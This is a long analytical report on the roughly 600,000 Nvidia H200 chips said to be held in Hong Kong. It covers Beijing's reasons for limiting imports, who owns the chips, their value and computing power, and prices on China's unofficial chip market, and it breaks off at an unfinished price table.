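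The shortage also complicates this explanation. If Chinese chipmakers already sell everything they can produce, keeping several hundred thousand H200s out of the mainland wins them no extra sales today. The benefit would have to come later, because a company that fills its data centres with Nvidia hardware and writes its software for it has less reason to switch when domestic production grows. Trivium China read the July terms this way, as "just enough" chips to keep Chinese laboratories training without crowding out domestic efforts to make training chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that opposes the sales, read them the same way in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), calling the purchases a "reversible measure" that bought time for a fuller move to Chinese chips.

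Fear of dependence is a separate motive, though the two often go together. Beijing worries that Washington could cut off a supplier that Chinese companies had come to rely on. Zheng Shanjie, who heads the NDRC, wrote in the People's Daily on 20 April that limited access to some technologies still left China at risk of being "strangled" in crucial areas, according to MERICS's *China is "securitizing" its economy*. He was writing about the economy in general, but his commission decides the conditions on H200 purchases.

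The same month, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two sets of regulations on economic security. Only one person, a source who spoke to Reuters in May, has connected them to the H200, saying they prompted a government-wide search for foreign dependencies in critical technology, which increased scrutiny of the chip. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) and MERICS both describe rules aimed mainly at companies whose conduct might damage Chinese supply chains, for instance by moving production abroad, and neither mentions a limit on chip imports. The regulations took effect in April, so they might explain why orders stalled in the spring, but not the customs block in January.

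Fear of dependence could also be a reason to import more chips. An H200 already in a Chinese data centre would keep working if Washington later banned further sales, so a government that expected a ban might buy as many as it could beforehand. The fear leads to a limit only if officials worry less about losing supply than about companies with plenty of Nvidia chips putting off learning to work with anything else. That worry is hard to tell apart from the wish to protect domestic chipmakers.

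The evidence for security concerns is more specific. Reuters reported in May that Beijing was uneasy about tampering or hidden vulnerabilities because licensed H200s detour through the United States, though nobody has reported finding either. The concern predates that route, since the 2025 guidance against the H20 was strongest for government and national security work. The proposal to keep H200s out of finance and energy and the July condition about public data make the most sense as security measures.

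But security concerns do not explain why Beijing wanted to limit the total number of chips. If the chips might contain a hidden flaw, 10,000 of them in a ByteDance data centre are already a risk, and if they are safe enough for public data, importing 400,000 is about as safe as importing 200,000. Security reviewers also would not normally consider whether a Chinese product could do the same job.

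Beijing may also have used the chips as a bargaining tool in trade talks, as Reuters suggested in January. Some of the timing supports this. Trump allowed the sales after trade negotiations with China, and Beijing gave its first approvals while Huang was visiting the country. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) interpreted the approvals as a sign of improving relations before Trump's planned April visit.

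Later events give less support to the idea that Beijing was withholding approval as leverage in trade talks. In April, Lutnick appeared to retreat from a pledge to bring back a rule restricting technology exports to thousands of Chinese companies, saying it was part of the balance of the wider trade agreement. No H200 deliveries followed in the next three weeks. Trump then took Huang with him to Beijing in May, which raised hopes that the sales would go ahead. That summit was the obvious time for Beijing to give its approval, but the next sign of movement didn't come until July, and The Information's sources attributed it to a chip shortage.

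Bargaining may still have affected when Beijing let news of approvals out. Trivium China pointed out that limited imports would allow Trump to claim a success while Beijing gave up little. That would help explain why the approvals made headlines but brought in very few chips, though no source has described officials planning it that way.

### Why training and not inference

The decision to allow the chips for training only is useful evidence, because the proposed motives would not all lead to it.

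Allowing a limited number of H200s for training, but not for inference, follows most directly from the aim of protecting domestic chipmakers. Chinese chips can already handle inference, and demand for it grows with every new user of an AI service, so reserving it for them gives domestic companies a large and expanding market. These companies lose fewer sales when H200s are allowed for training, because fewer of their chips can compete there. The limit on numbers preserves some demand for Chinese training chips as they improve.

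Fear of dependence has more mixed implications. Engineers can adapt a trained model to run on other chips, so if Washington cut off supplies, a Chinese chatbot could keep running on domestic hardware and only development of the next model would suffer. But Chinese developers rely on Nvidia's software most for training, and would find it hardest to switch there. An official mainly concerned about dependence might therefore want them to start switching there first.

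The distinction has no obvious use in bargaining. The US government collects the same duty and Nvidia receives the same price whatever a Chinese company does with its H200s. American critics of the sales would also be unlikely to welcome the restriction, since they worry that the chips will help China train more capable models. Beijing could pressure Washington simply by changing how many chips it releases or when.

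Security concerns would explain the training limit, but only in combination with the rule that the data be public. A company can train a model on public text without putting anything confidential on the chips, but running a chatbot means processing whatever users type, including medical questions and business plans. A wish to protect domestic chipmakers would explain the training limit but not the public-data rule, so that rule is the best evidence that officials were also worried about the security of the chips themselves.

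## Why the chips are in Hong Kong, who holds them and what they are worth

US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Chinese customs treats it as outside the mainland. A company with an American licence can therefore send H200s to Hong Kong without Beijing's import approval, but it needs that approval to move them to the mainland. At $27,000 a chip, the price Reuters' sources gave in December 2025, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16.2 billion. Nvidia's accounts suggest that its customers had bought at most about a fifth of that number by late October, so Nvidia probably still owns most of the chips.

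### Hong Kong's two legal positions

The Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution since it returned to Chinese rule in 1997, makes the city a separate customs territory. Goods from abroad clear Hong Kong customs. If they continue to Shenzhen, just across the boundary, they count as imports into the mainland and must clear mainland customs too. The January 2026 instruction to keep out the H200 applied at this second check.

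More than half of China's chip imports go through Hong Kong, about $124 billion worth between January and May, according to The Next Web. A stock worth $16.2 billion would equal about three weeks of that trade, so the city's warehouses and freight companies could handle it without much trouble.

The United States also used to treat Hong Kong as a separate destination in its export rules, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) took the city off the list that December. The change carried out a July 2020 executive order responding to new security measures that Beijing had imposed on Hong Kong. The bureau argued that these measures undermined the city's autonomy and made it more likely that sensitive American technology would reach unauthorised users in China.

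Exporters use a chart that lists reasons for control by country to check whether they need a licence. Barr (2020), in *BIS Removes Hong Kong as a 'Separate Destination' under the EAR*, explained that China's entry in the chart now governs exports to Hong Kong. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Clarification on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Mandatory Filing Requirements* (2020) confirmed that exporters must also follow the electronic filing rules for China when they ship controlled goods to the city.

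Nvidia therefore needs a licence to send an H200 to Hong Kong, just as it would for Beijing, even if the chip is only going into a warehouse. If the whole stock arrived lawfully, BIS has licensed every chip, an American laboratory has tested samples, and the US government has collected its tariff, so only the Chinese approval is missing.

### Beijing's instruction to use the chips there

In August the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had told companies they could ship H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. According to Reuters' summary of the report, which it could not immediately verify, Beijing wanted to keep the chips outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers. Tom's Hardware interpreted the instruction as covering most of the chips each company had US permission to buy.

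A chip in Hong Kong can be almost as useful to a company as one in Shenzhen, because engineers on the mainland can run training jobs on it over a network. The stated reason for the instruction is therefore a little odd, because an H200 training a model in Hong Kong replaces a domestic chip just as one on the mainland does. The instruction would protect Chinese chipmakers only if it kept mainland data centres free for their products, or if companies could not run many chips in Hong Kong.

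The second condition certainly holds. Hong Kong is short of land and electricity for data centres, and TechRepublic, citing Tom's Hardware, put the total installed capacity of the city's data centres at only about 581 megawatts. Each H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them could draw 420 megawatts for the chips alone. A complete server with eight H200s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, according to Nvidia's specifications. The 75,000 servers needed to hold all the chips could therefore draw about 765 megawatts before cooling, roughly a third more than the city's total data-centre capacity.

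Hong Kong could manage a batch of 10,000 chips, which would need about 13 megawatts, or 2 per cent of the city's data-centre capacity. But a company that installed 100,000, the most Washington would allow it, according to the Financial Times, would need more than a fifth. Other customers already occupy many of the data centres, and a new one takes years to build. A person familiar with the situation told the newspaper that companies all wanted the chips but had trouble putting them to use in Hong Kong, and hoped that Beijing would gradually loosen its control.

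Companies that followed the instruction could send large numbers of H200s to Hong Kong, but they could run only a small share there and could not bring the rest to mainland China. They would therefore have had good reason to leave most of the chips in boxes.

### Stored chips and running chips

The Financial Times described Hong Kong as a place to use H200s, while Reuters wrote in November that the 600,000 were stored there and awaiting shipment. Both could be right if they were describing different chips. But a count of all the H200s that had arrived in the city could easily have included some already running.

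The power shortage limits how much this could distort the figure. If companies had secured a tenth of the city's data-centre capacity for H200 servers, they could have run about 45,000 chips. Even if they had run five times as many, most of a stock of 600,000 would have been idle.

Several large companies each received 10,000 chips, but their current location is less clear. The Next Web doubted that the chips had reached the mainland, because Beijing had told companies to keep the hardware in Hong Kong.

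The wording of the November report, as AsiaOne carried it, suggests the chips went to the mainland rather than Hong Kong. Reuters' sources said China had "allowed entry" for some of the chips. H200s do not need Beijing's import approval to enter Hong Kong, so the permission makes sense only if the chips were going to the mainland. Still, the person who gave the figure of 10,000 said only that the companies had "obtained" the chips, which they could have done in either place. Their location makes little difference to the size of the stock. If five companies had received 10,000 each and all were still in Hong Kong, they would make up a twelfth of the 600,000.

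### How the stock built up

At the end of 2025 Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in inventory, and Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than two million, worth about $54 billion. Nvidia evidently doubted that it would receive all of this money. Reuters reported in early January that the company was asking Chinese customers to pay in full before delivery, so they would bear the risk that Beijing would refuse to let the chips in.

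Very few customers seem to have accepted those terms at first. Nvidia's report for the quarter to 26 July (Nvidia, 2026) listed $160 million of advance payments from customers as of 25 January. Even if all of it had come from China, that would have paid for about 6,000 H200s. The two million orders were therefore mostly expressions of interest, at least when Beijing's customs officials blocked the chip in mid-January.

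The block also affected production. The Financial Times reported later that month that companies making parts for the H200 had paused work. In March Huang said Nvidia was restarting production, but Chinese demand did not lead to sales that spring. In the six months to 26 July, Nvidia took a charge of $0.4 billion for H200 chips and supply orders it did not expect to use.

This charge is small compared with the $4.5 billion charge Nvidia took for the H20 in 2025, which was more than eleven times as large. The difference probably reflects where Nvidia could sell the two chips. It had designed the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it, while customers in the United States and many other countries could buy the H200. A company has to write down inventory only when it expects to sell the goods for less than they cost. Nvidia could therefore have held many unsold H200s and still taken a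 small charge, as long as it thought someone would eventually buy them.

By August the Financial Times estimated that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware and TechRepublic repeated the estimate, but neither said where the chips were. If the estimate is right, Nvidia's inventory had fallen by about 200,000 since the start of the year. Sales to China can explain only a small part of that drop, so most of those chips must have gone to customers elsewhere, unless Nvidia had set some aside for other markets from the start.

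Trade with China then picked up. Lenovo and other Nvidia partners began offering H200 servers to Chinese customers again in mid-August, around the time the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent became known. Three months later, Reuters' two sources put the number of H200 chips in Hong Kong at 600,000.

The August and November figures may describe largely the same chips. Nvidia's 500,000 plus the H200s that Chinese customers had already bought would total somewhat more than 500,000. That is close to 600,000, given that both figures are rough estimates from different anonymous sources. The main difference is that the Financial Times figure is for chips described as Nvidia's, while the Reuters figure is for chips described as being in Hong Kong.

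### How many chips Nvidia has sold to China

Kress's statement on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China is the best public evidence of how many chips customers have bought, because it was made on the record by the executive responsible for the accounts. The sales surprised investors because Nvidia had assumed in August that it would earn nothing from data-centre computing in China that quarter. The company expected total revenue of about $108 billion and reported $115.8 billion. The Chinese sales account for just under a third of the difference.

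At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. Nvidia's reports also rule out large sales in earlier quarters, when customers could have bought some of the rest of the stock. Kress said in May that the H200 had earned nothing in China. In August the company disclosed that it had made only "a fraction of the allowed shipments" under its licences, and that these had brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter. That revenue was $89.0 billion, so licensed sales were below $890 million.

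| Quarter ending | Licensed Hopper sales to China | Equivalent in H200s at $27,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 | None | None |
| 26 July 2026 | Less than $890 million | Fewer than 33,000 |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | About 89,000 |
| Total | Less than $3.3 billion | Fewer than 122,000 |

Reuters published its report less than two weeks after the last of these quarters ended, so any further sales in that time cannot have been large. According to AsiaOne, Kress said that Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter, which began on 26 October, did not include any licensed Hopper products. If Nvidia had sold several hundred thousand more chips by then, the forecast would have had billions of dollars of revenue to include.

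At the reported price, Nvidia had sold fewer than 122,000 licensed chips, leaving at least 478,000 of a stock of 600,000 unsold. For the sales to cover the whole stock, the average price would have to be below $5,500, about a fifth of the reported price. Nvidia would have had little reason to sell so cheaply when it could offer the same chips to customers in other countries and also had to bear the American tariff.

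Nvidia's revenue from China is very weak evidence of how many H200s went to Hong Kong, though it seems to conflict with the previous figure from the company's accounts. Nvidia reported $7.9 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in the quarter to 26 July, almost twice as much as a year earlier. But it assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, not where the chips go. The figure can include products that a Chinese company bought for use abroad, as well as gaming and workstation chips that do not need a licence.

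### Who owns the chips

A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, even if the customer pays later. The limit of 122,000 chips therefore includes any that a Chinese company had accepted but not yet paid for. It also includes chips that belonged to an approved distributor such as Lenovo, since Nvidia counts distributors and server makers among its direct customers.

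The companies that ordered those chips had already received some of them. If five companies had received 10,000 each, at most about 72,000 would remain that customers owned but had not received, or had left in storage. The Financial Times' account of companies sending their own processors to Hong Kong would fit a stock of that size, but it cannot explain one of 600,000.

Advance payments also show that Chinese companies had not paid for most of the stock by the end of July. Customers' advance payments to Nvidia had risen to $2.8 billion by 26 July, enough to pay for about 104,000 H200s if Chinese buyers had provided all of it. Paying for all 600,000 would have taken nearly six times as much. Nvidia does not say who paid, and many of its customers might pay early to secure its newer chips. Chinese companies may have paid more since then.

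That leaves Nvidia as the most likely owner, and its inventory in July was large enough to include the chips. The company held $6.9 billion of finished goods on 26 July, and businesses value inventory at what it cost them. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products, was 75 per cent that quarter. If the H200 earns the same margin, a chip that sells for $27,000 costs about $6,750 to make, and the 500,000 chips that the Financial Times reported would account for $3.4 billion, or half of the finished goods. That would be a large share for an old chip at a company that mostly sells Blackwell systems.

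The American tariff makes it harder to believe that Nvidia owns so many chips in Hong Kong. To put 478,000 unsold H200s there lawfully, Nvidia would first have had to pay the non-refundable tariff on all of them, and it says it has not been able to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. The tariff would have been about $3.2 billion if customs valued the chips at $27,000 each, or $0.8 billion if customs accepted their estimated production cost. Nvidia would have risked this money on chips that no customer had yet accepted and that Beijing might never admit.

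Keeping the chips in Taiwan until a buyer had import approval would have been much cheaper, so the figure of 600,000 may cover all the H200s intended for China, with only some of them in Hong Kong. Someone who knew how many chips were waiting for Beijing's decision could have given Reuters that number without knowing where each one was. There is no direct evidence for this explanation, but it would account for the similar figure in August, the low sales and the size of the tariff bill.

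The chips could also have reached Hong Kong without a licence. If Nvidia sold H200s to a company in another country that then sent them on, Nvidia's accounts would show an ordinary sale outside China. Reuters' sources described indirect routes, but only for small quantities. Anyone holding hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips would have little reason to leave them in Hong Kong waiting for official permission.

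Nvidia's report for the quarter to 25 October should show whether its finished goods grew as the stock built up. *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company missed the 4 December deadline for filing it. The accounts published so far support a fairly firm conclusion that Chinese companies do not own most of the chips, and a weaker one that Nvidia does.

### What the stock is worth

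The $16.2 billion estimate multiplies the number of chips by a price per chip, and both figures come from anonymous sources in reports published 11 months apart. Reuters' sources gave the price when Chinese companies were placing their first orders, before the customs block and before anyone had taken delivery. Nvidia has not published a price for licensed H200s in China, and the price it agreed with ByteDance or Tencent in the summer may have been different.

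A much lower figure of $5.4 billion has also circulated for the idle chips in Hong Kong, but it is based on an arithmetic error. It appears in the headline of Prior (2026), *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia (NASDAQ*. The article multiplies a price of $27,000 by estimated Chinese demand of two million chips and gets $5.4 billion instead of $54 billion. The headline then applies the wrong total to the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. That would value them at only $9,000 each, a third of the price in the same article.

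The table compares the estimates. The production cost assumes that Nvidia earns its usual margin on the H200.

| Basis | Per chip | 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Price reported in December 2025 | $27,000 | $16.2 billion |
| The same price, less a 25 per cent tariff | $20,250 | $12.2 billion |
| Prior's headline figure | $9,000 | $5.4 billion |
| Estimated production cost | $6,750 | $4.1 billion |

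The right figure depends on whose gain or loss is being measured. A Chinese company that had bought its chips could lose the full price, which would be about $2 billion for a company with 75,000 chips, the limit in the licences issued by May. If Nvidia still owned the stock and could not sell it to anyone, it would lose what it had spent on production and tariffs, as well as the profit it had hoped to make. Sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking far more than $27,000 a chip by October, but those prices depended on scarcity and would fall quickly if 600,000 chips crossed the border.

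Even the highest figure in the table, $16.2 billion, equals only about two weeks of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Those sales were $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to the company's results announcement.

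## How much computing power 600,000 H200 chips provide

At full speed, 600,000 H200s could perform about 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) per second. A company running all of them in one place would own one of the largest AI data centres in the world, and could repeat the largest publicly known training run in under a month. But the chips are meant for around ten rival companies. With the 10,000 that several of them have reportedly received, the same run would take about four years.

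### What one chip can do

Nvidia lists the H200's speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers. Developers use the shortest numbers that do not make a model noticeably worse. Both of Nvidia's figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that works only if the developer has set half of a model's numbers to zero so that the chip can skip them. Without sparsity, the chip is half as fast. Lenovo Press, which publishes guides to Lenovo's servers, lists these "dense" speeds as 990 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit. The calculations below use dense speeds, with 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers.

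| | One H200 | 600,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, dense | 989 trillion FLOP per second | 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP per second |
| 8-bit speed, dense | 1,979 trillion FLOP per second | 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP per second |
| Memory | 141 gigabytes | 85 million gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 terabytes per second | 2.9 million terabytes per second |
| Maximum power, chip only | 700 watts | 420 megawatts |
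| Maximum power, including the rest of the server | 1,275 watts | 765 megawatts |

When a chip runs a finished model, arithmetic speed often matters less than memory speed. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights, which fill 70 gigabytes when stored as 8-bit numbers. The chip has to read all of them from memory to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 68 tokens per second for a single user. The arithmetic for those tokens takes up only about half of one per cent of the chip's 8-bit speed, and its calculating units are idle the rest of the time because the data hasn't arrived.

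Operators get around this by answering many users at once, so the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. But each conversation also needs its own memory to store intermediate results from the text so far. An H200 has 71 gigabytes left for this after loading the 70-billion-weight model. The H100, an earlier Hopper chip with the same arithmetic speed but only 80 gigabytes of memory, has 10 left. In Nvidia's own test with Llama 2, the H200 handled 32 requests at a time and the H100 eight, and the H200 produced text 1.9 times as fast entirely because of its memory.

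Training uses more of a chip's arithmetic capacity because it processes large amounts of text together. Memory still helps, since a training run must store several numbers for each weight. With more memory per chip, developers can split a model across fewer chips, which then spend less time exchanging results.

### The stock compared with the largest data centres

Servers for all 600,000 chips would draw up to 765 megawatts. The research group Epoch AI ranks data centres by a similar measure, IT power, which includes the electricity needed for computing hardware but not for cooling.

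In September, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by xAI's parent company SpaceX, first among AI data centers by power capacity. By 6 November, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic had overtaken it, with about 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Before cooling, the stock would need about four fifths as much power as Colossus 2. Cooling would bring its total to between about 920 and 1,070 megawatts, based on Epoch's allowances for different kinds of operator. These comparisons are rough because Epoch expects about one in five of its estimates to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

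Electricity use is only a loose guide to computing power, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's dense 8-bit speed by that of an H100. An H200 counts as exactly one, so the stock is 600,000 H100-equivalents. Because the measure excludes memory, it understates the H200's value for inference.

New Carlisle is the closest match to the stock, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. Colossus 2 has far more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the same site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 must therefore have about 1.2 million, nearly twice as many as the stock. It uses about a quarter more power than the stock would.

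### How long a large training run would take

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The time a group of chips would need for a run of that size equals the number of operations divided by the speed the chips actually reach together.

That speed is well below the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another, and some break down. This calculation assumes 40 per cent of the peak, which is plausible for a well-managed run but is not a measured figure. The whole stock would then perform about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP per second and finish in 24 days. It would take 33 days at 30 per cent of the peak and about 20 days at 50 per cent.

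| Chips | What the number represents | Maximum server power | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Reported deliveries to one company | 13 megawatts | 4 years |
| 75,000 | Limit per buyer in the licences issued by May | 96 megawatts | 6.4 months |
| 100,000 | Higher limit reported in August | 128 megawatts | 4.8 months |
| 200,000 | The most Beijing's July plan was likely to allow | 255 megawatts | 2.4 months |
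| 600,000 | The stock | 765 megawatts | 24 days |

These times assume training with 16-bit numbers. Epoch believes major AI companies now also train with 8-bit numbers, which could cut the times by up to half.

A four-year run makes no commercial sense, since the model would be obsolete long before training finished. A company with 10,000 H200s would train a smaller model. In three months it could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixteenth of the Grok 4 total. It could also use the chips for experiments, or add them to the Nvidia hardware it already has.

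Grok 4 is also a dated comparison. Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so newer models may well have used more computing power without appearing in Epoch's figures. Epoch estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A training run five times the size of Grok 4's would take four months on all 600,000 chips, or two years for a company with 100,000.

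### Why no company could use the whole stock this way

The 24-day figure assumes that one company controls every chip. If ten companies shared the stock equally, each would have 60,000 chips and would need about eight months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Together they could train ten such models in that time, the same number that one company could train using all the chips.

Each company would also split its share of the chips among several uses. OpenAI used roughly half its computing in 2025 for research and training and half to serve users, according to Epoch AI. Beijing's July terms, which reserved the H200 for training, would rule out using the chips to serve users, if officials could enforce them. But AI companies also need chips for the many experiments they run before they commit to a large training run.

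The chips would then need a building with enough electricity. xAI's Colossus 1 was the largest AI data centre in the world when it launched in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The record for a single data centre had reached 300,000 by June 2025 and has doubled about every seven months since that launch, according to Epoch AI. On that trend, a data centre holding the whole stock would have been the largest in the world as recently as January 2026. Huawei's Horinger site has 170 megawatts of IT power, less than a quarter of what the stock needs, and Epoch expects it to reach only 351 megawatts by early 2028. Chinese companies could instead spread the chips over many sites, which would work well for inference, but a single training run is much harder to run efficiently across several distant sites.

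Even within one site, the network limits how well the chips work together. An H200 can send 450 gigabytes per second to the seven other chips in its server, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. Data sent to other servers travels over a separate, much slower network. As a developer adds servers, the chips exchange more over that network and spend more time waiting for data. The assumption of 40 per cent is therefore reasonable for 10,000 chips but optimistic for 600,000.

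### The H200 against other chips

Epoch AI counts an H20 as 0.15 of an H100, so an H200 is nearly seven times as fast as an H20. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024, equivalent to 144,000 H100s. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong provide more than four times that computing power.

The table compares the H200 with the chips that Huawei is producing in 2026 and two other Nvidia models, the H100 and the B200, a Blackwell chip. The Huawei figures are estimates from Epoch, and the H100 and B200 specifications come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

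| Chip | 8-bit speed (H200 = 1) | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Chips needed to match the stock's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 128 | 3.2 | 780,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.2 million |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 | 1.2 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 | 600,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 | 600,000 |
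| Nvidia B200 | 2.3 | 180 | 8.0 | 260,000 |

Huawei's 2026 chips are rated slower than the 910C, its best chip of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this is because of manufacturing. TSMC reportedly made many of the processors inside the 910C, but Huawei now depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose process is less advanced. A large piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect than a small one, so Huawei probably made the pieces smaller to get more working chips from each wafer.

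The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same processor but different memory. The 950PR has a third of the H200's memory bandwidth. Huawei designed it for the first stage of inference, in which a chip processes the user's whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has five sixths of the H200's bandwidth and suits the second stage, in which the chip generates the answer token by token.

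The H200 is twice as fast as the 950DT at arithmetic but has only a fifth more bandwidth, so its advantage is much larger for training than for writing answers. This difference and the Ascend 950's ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers both fit the distinction Beijing made in July between training and inference. The Ascend 950 performs about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The H200 cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers, so for a model that works well with them, the Huawei chip roughly equals the H200's best speed.

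In practice, Huawei's chips probably fall further behind than the table shows, because Nvidia's software is more mature and uses more of each chip's capacity. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips with fast links, compared with eight H200s in a server. But the extra chips use a lot of electricity. Horinger, which runs on the 910C and the older 910B, provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt by Epoch's estimates, while H200 servers would provide about 780. Matching the computing power of the 600,000 H200s at Horinger's rate would take nearly 1,300 megawatts instead of 765.

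The H200 is much weaker than Nvidia's current products. A B200 is 2.3 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. It can also use 4-bit numbers, which makes it up to 4.5 times as fast as the H200 for models that suit them. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, more than four and a half times the H200's. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, mostly Rubin and the later Blackwell models, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. By that estimate, the average chip Nvidia sells this year has the computing power of nearly four H200s, and about 154,000 of them would match the 600,000 H200s.

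### The stock's share of Chinese and world computing power

Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips in China, and many of them arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about two million H100-equivalents, and the chips held in Hong Kong would increase it by about 30 per cent.

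The 600,000 H200s would have increased China's computing power at the end of 2025 by between a fifth and two fifths. Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchases and domestic production. Adding Epoch's estimate of smuggling, which runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, gives a total between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. The wide range in the smuggling estimate is why the range for the increase is also wide.

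*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives two estimates near the top of that range. One writer counted chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and the foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing China's AI services and developers need, and got 2.8 million. They did not compare numbers until both had finished. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the second writer admitted to a good deal of guesswork and said both estimates could be wrong. The H200s held in Hong Kong would add 22 per cent to the 2.7 million total.

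The proportion also shrinks as China adds other chips. Epoch expects Huawei's production in 2026 to equal about 880,000 H100-equivalents, nearly one and a half times the stock. Adding that to Epoch's end-of-2025 figures brings China's total to about 2.7 million by the end of 2026, even without new imports. A better estimate of what the stock would add by then is a little over a fifth, rather than 30 per cent.

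The stock is small on a world scale, equal to less than 3 per cent of the computing power Nvidia will ship in 2026, or about ten days of production. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The stock equals about four weeks of those shipments.

Epoch estimates from customs records that about 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Bringing the whole stock into the mainland would raise China's share by less than three percentage points. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, nearly three times the stock. If ten Chinese buyers shared the stock equally, each would gain 60,000, fewer than the 103,000 that OpenAI had in 2023.

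## How Chinese companies get computing power without the stock

Chinese companies that cannot import H200s in large numbers have four other sources of computing power: smuggled Nvidia hardware, weaker Nvidia cards that comply with US export limits, rented chips in foreign data centres, and chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei. Each is in short supply or faces new restrictions. By late October 2026, sellers on the unofficial market were asking up to four times the licensed price for an H200, and Nvidia could make only a small share of the compliant cards Chinese companies had ordered. On 19 November the US government restricted the rental of chips abroad. Huawei's output is larger than the stock in Hong Kong, but its chips are weakest at large-scale training, which is what Chinese companies most want the H200 for.

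### The unofficial market

Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. A broker buys servers in a country where Nvidia can sell them freely, then ships them to China, as 方 explained in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post and Reuters.

AsiaOne, citing one person, reported an asking price of more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, or more than 750,000 yuan per chip. At 7 yuan to the dollar, that is about $107,000, four times the $27,000 that Reuters' sources gave for a licensed chip in December 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a server also contains ordinary processors, memory, network cards and power supplies. If those made up half the price, each H200 would still cost about $54,000, twice the licensed price. Nobody has reported that a buyer paid the asking price.

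A university tender gives a price for the chip alone. On 21 October, Northwestern Polytechnical University named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each (about $62,000, or 2.3 times the licensed price), according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The university is on the US Entity List of organisations that need a special licence to receive American technology. The tender result does not confirm that the cards arrived or show where they came from. The cards were the version of the H200 that plugs into an ordinary server, which is somewhat slower than the version in eight-chip servers. The two prices suggest that an unofficial H200 cost between two and four times as much as a licensed one.

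Export controls explain only part of the increase. H200 rental prices rose 143 per cent between the start of 2026 and October, according to a report by the venture capital firm a16z, summarised by 快科技 in *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026). The price of an H200 server in China tripled over a slightly longer period. Much of that rise may therefore reflect a general shortage of AI chips, which affects American buyers too.

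Prices rose faster for servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States does not license for China. The table shows prices for servers with the B300, Nvidia's later Blackwell model, except that the October figure is for Blackwell servers in general.

| Date | Price of an eight-chip server in China | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
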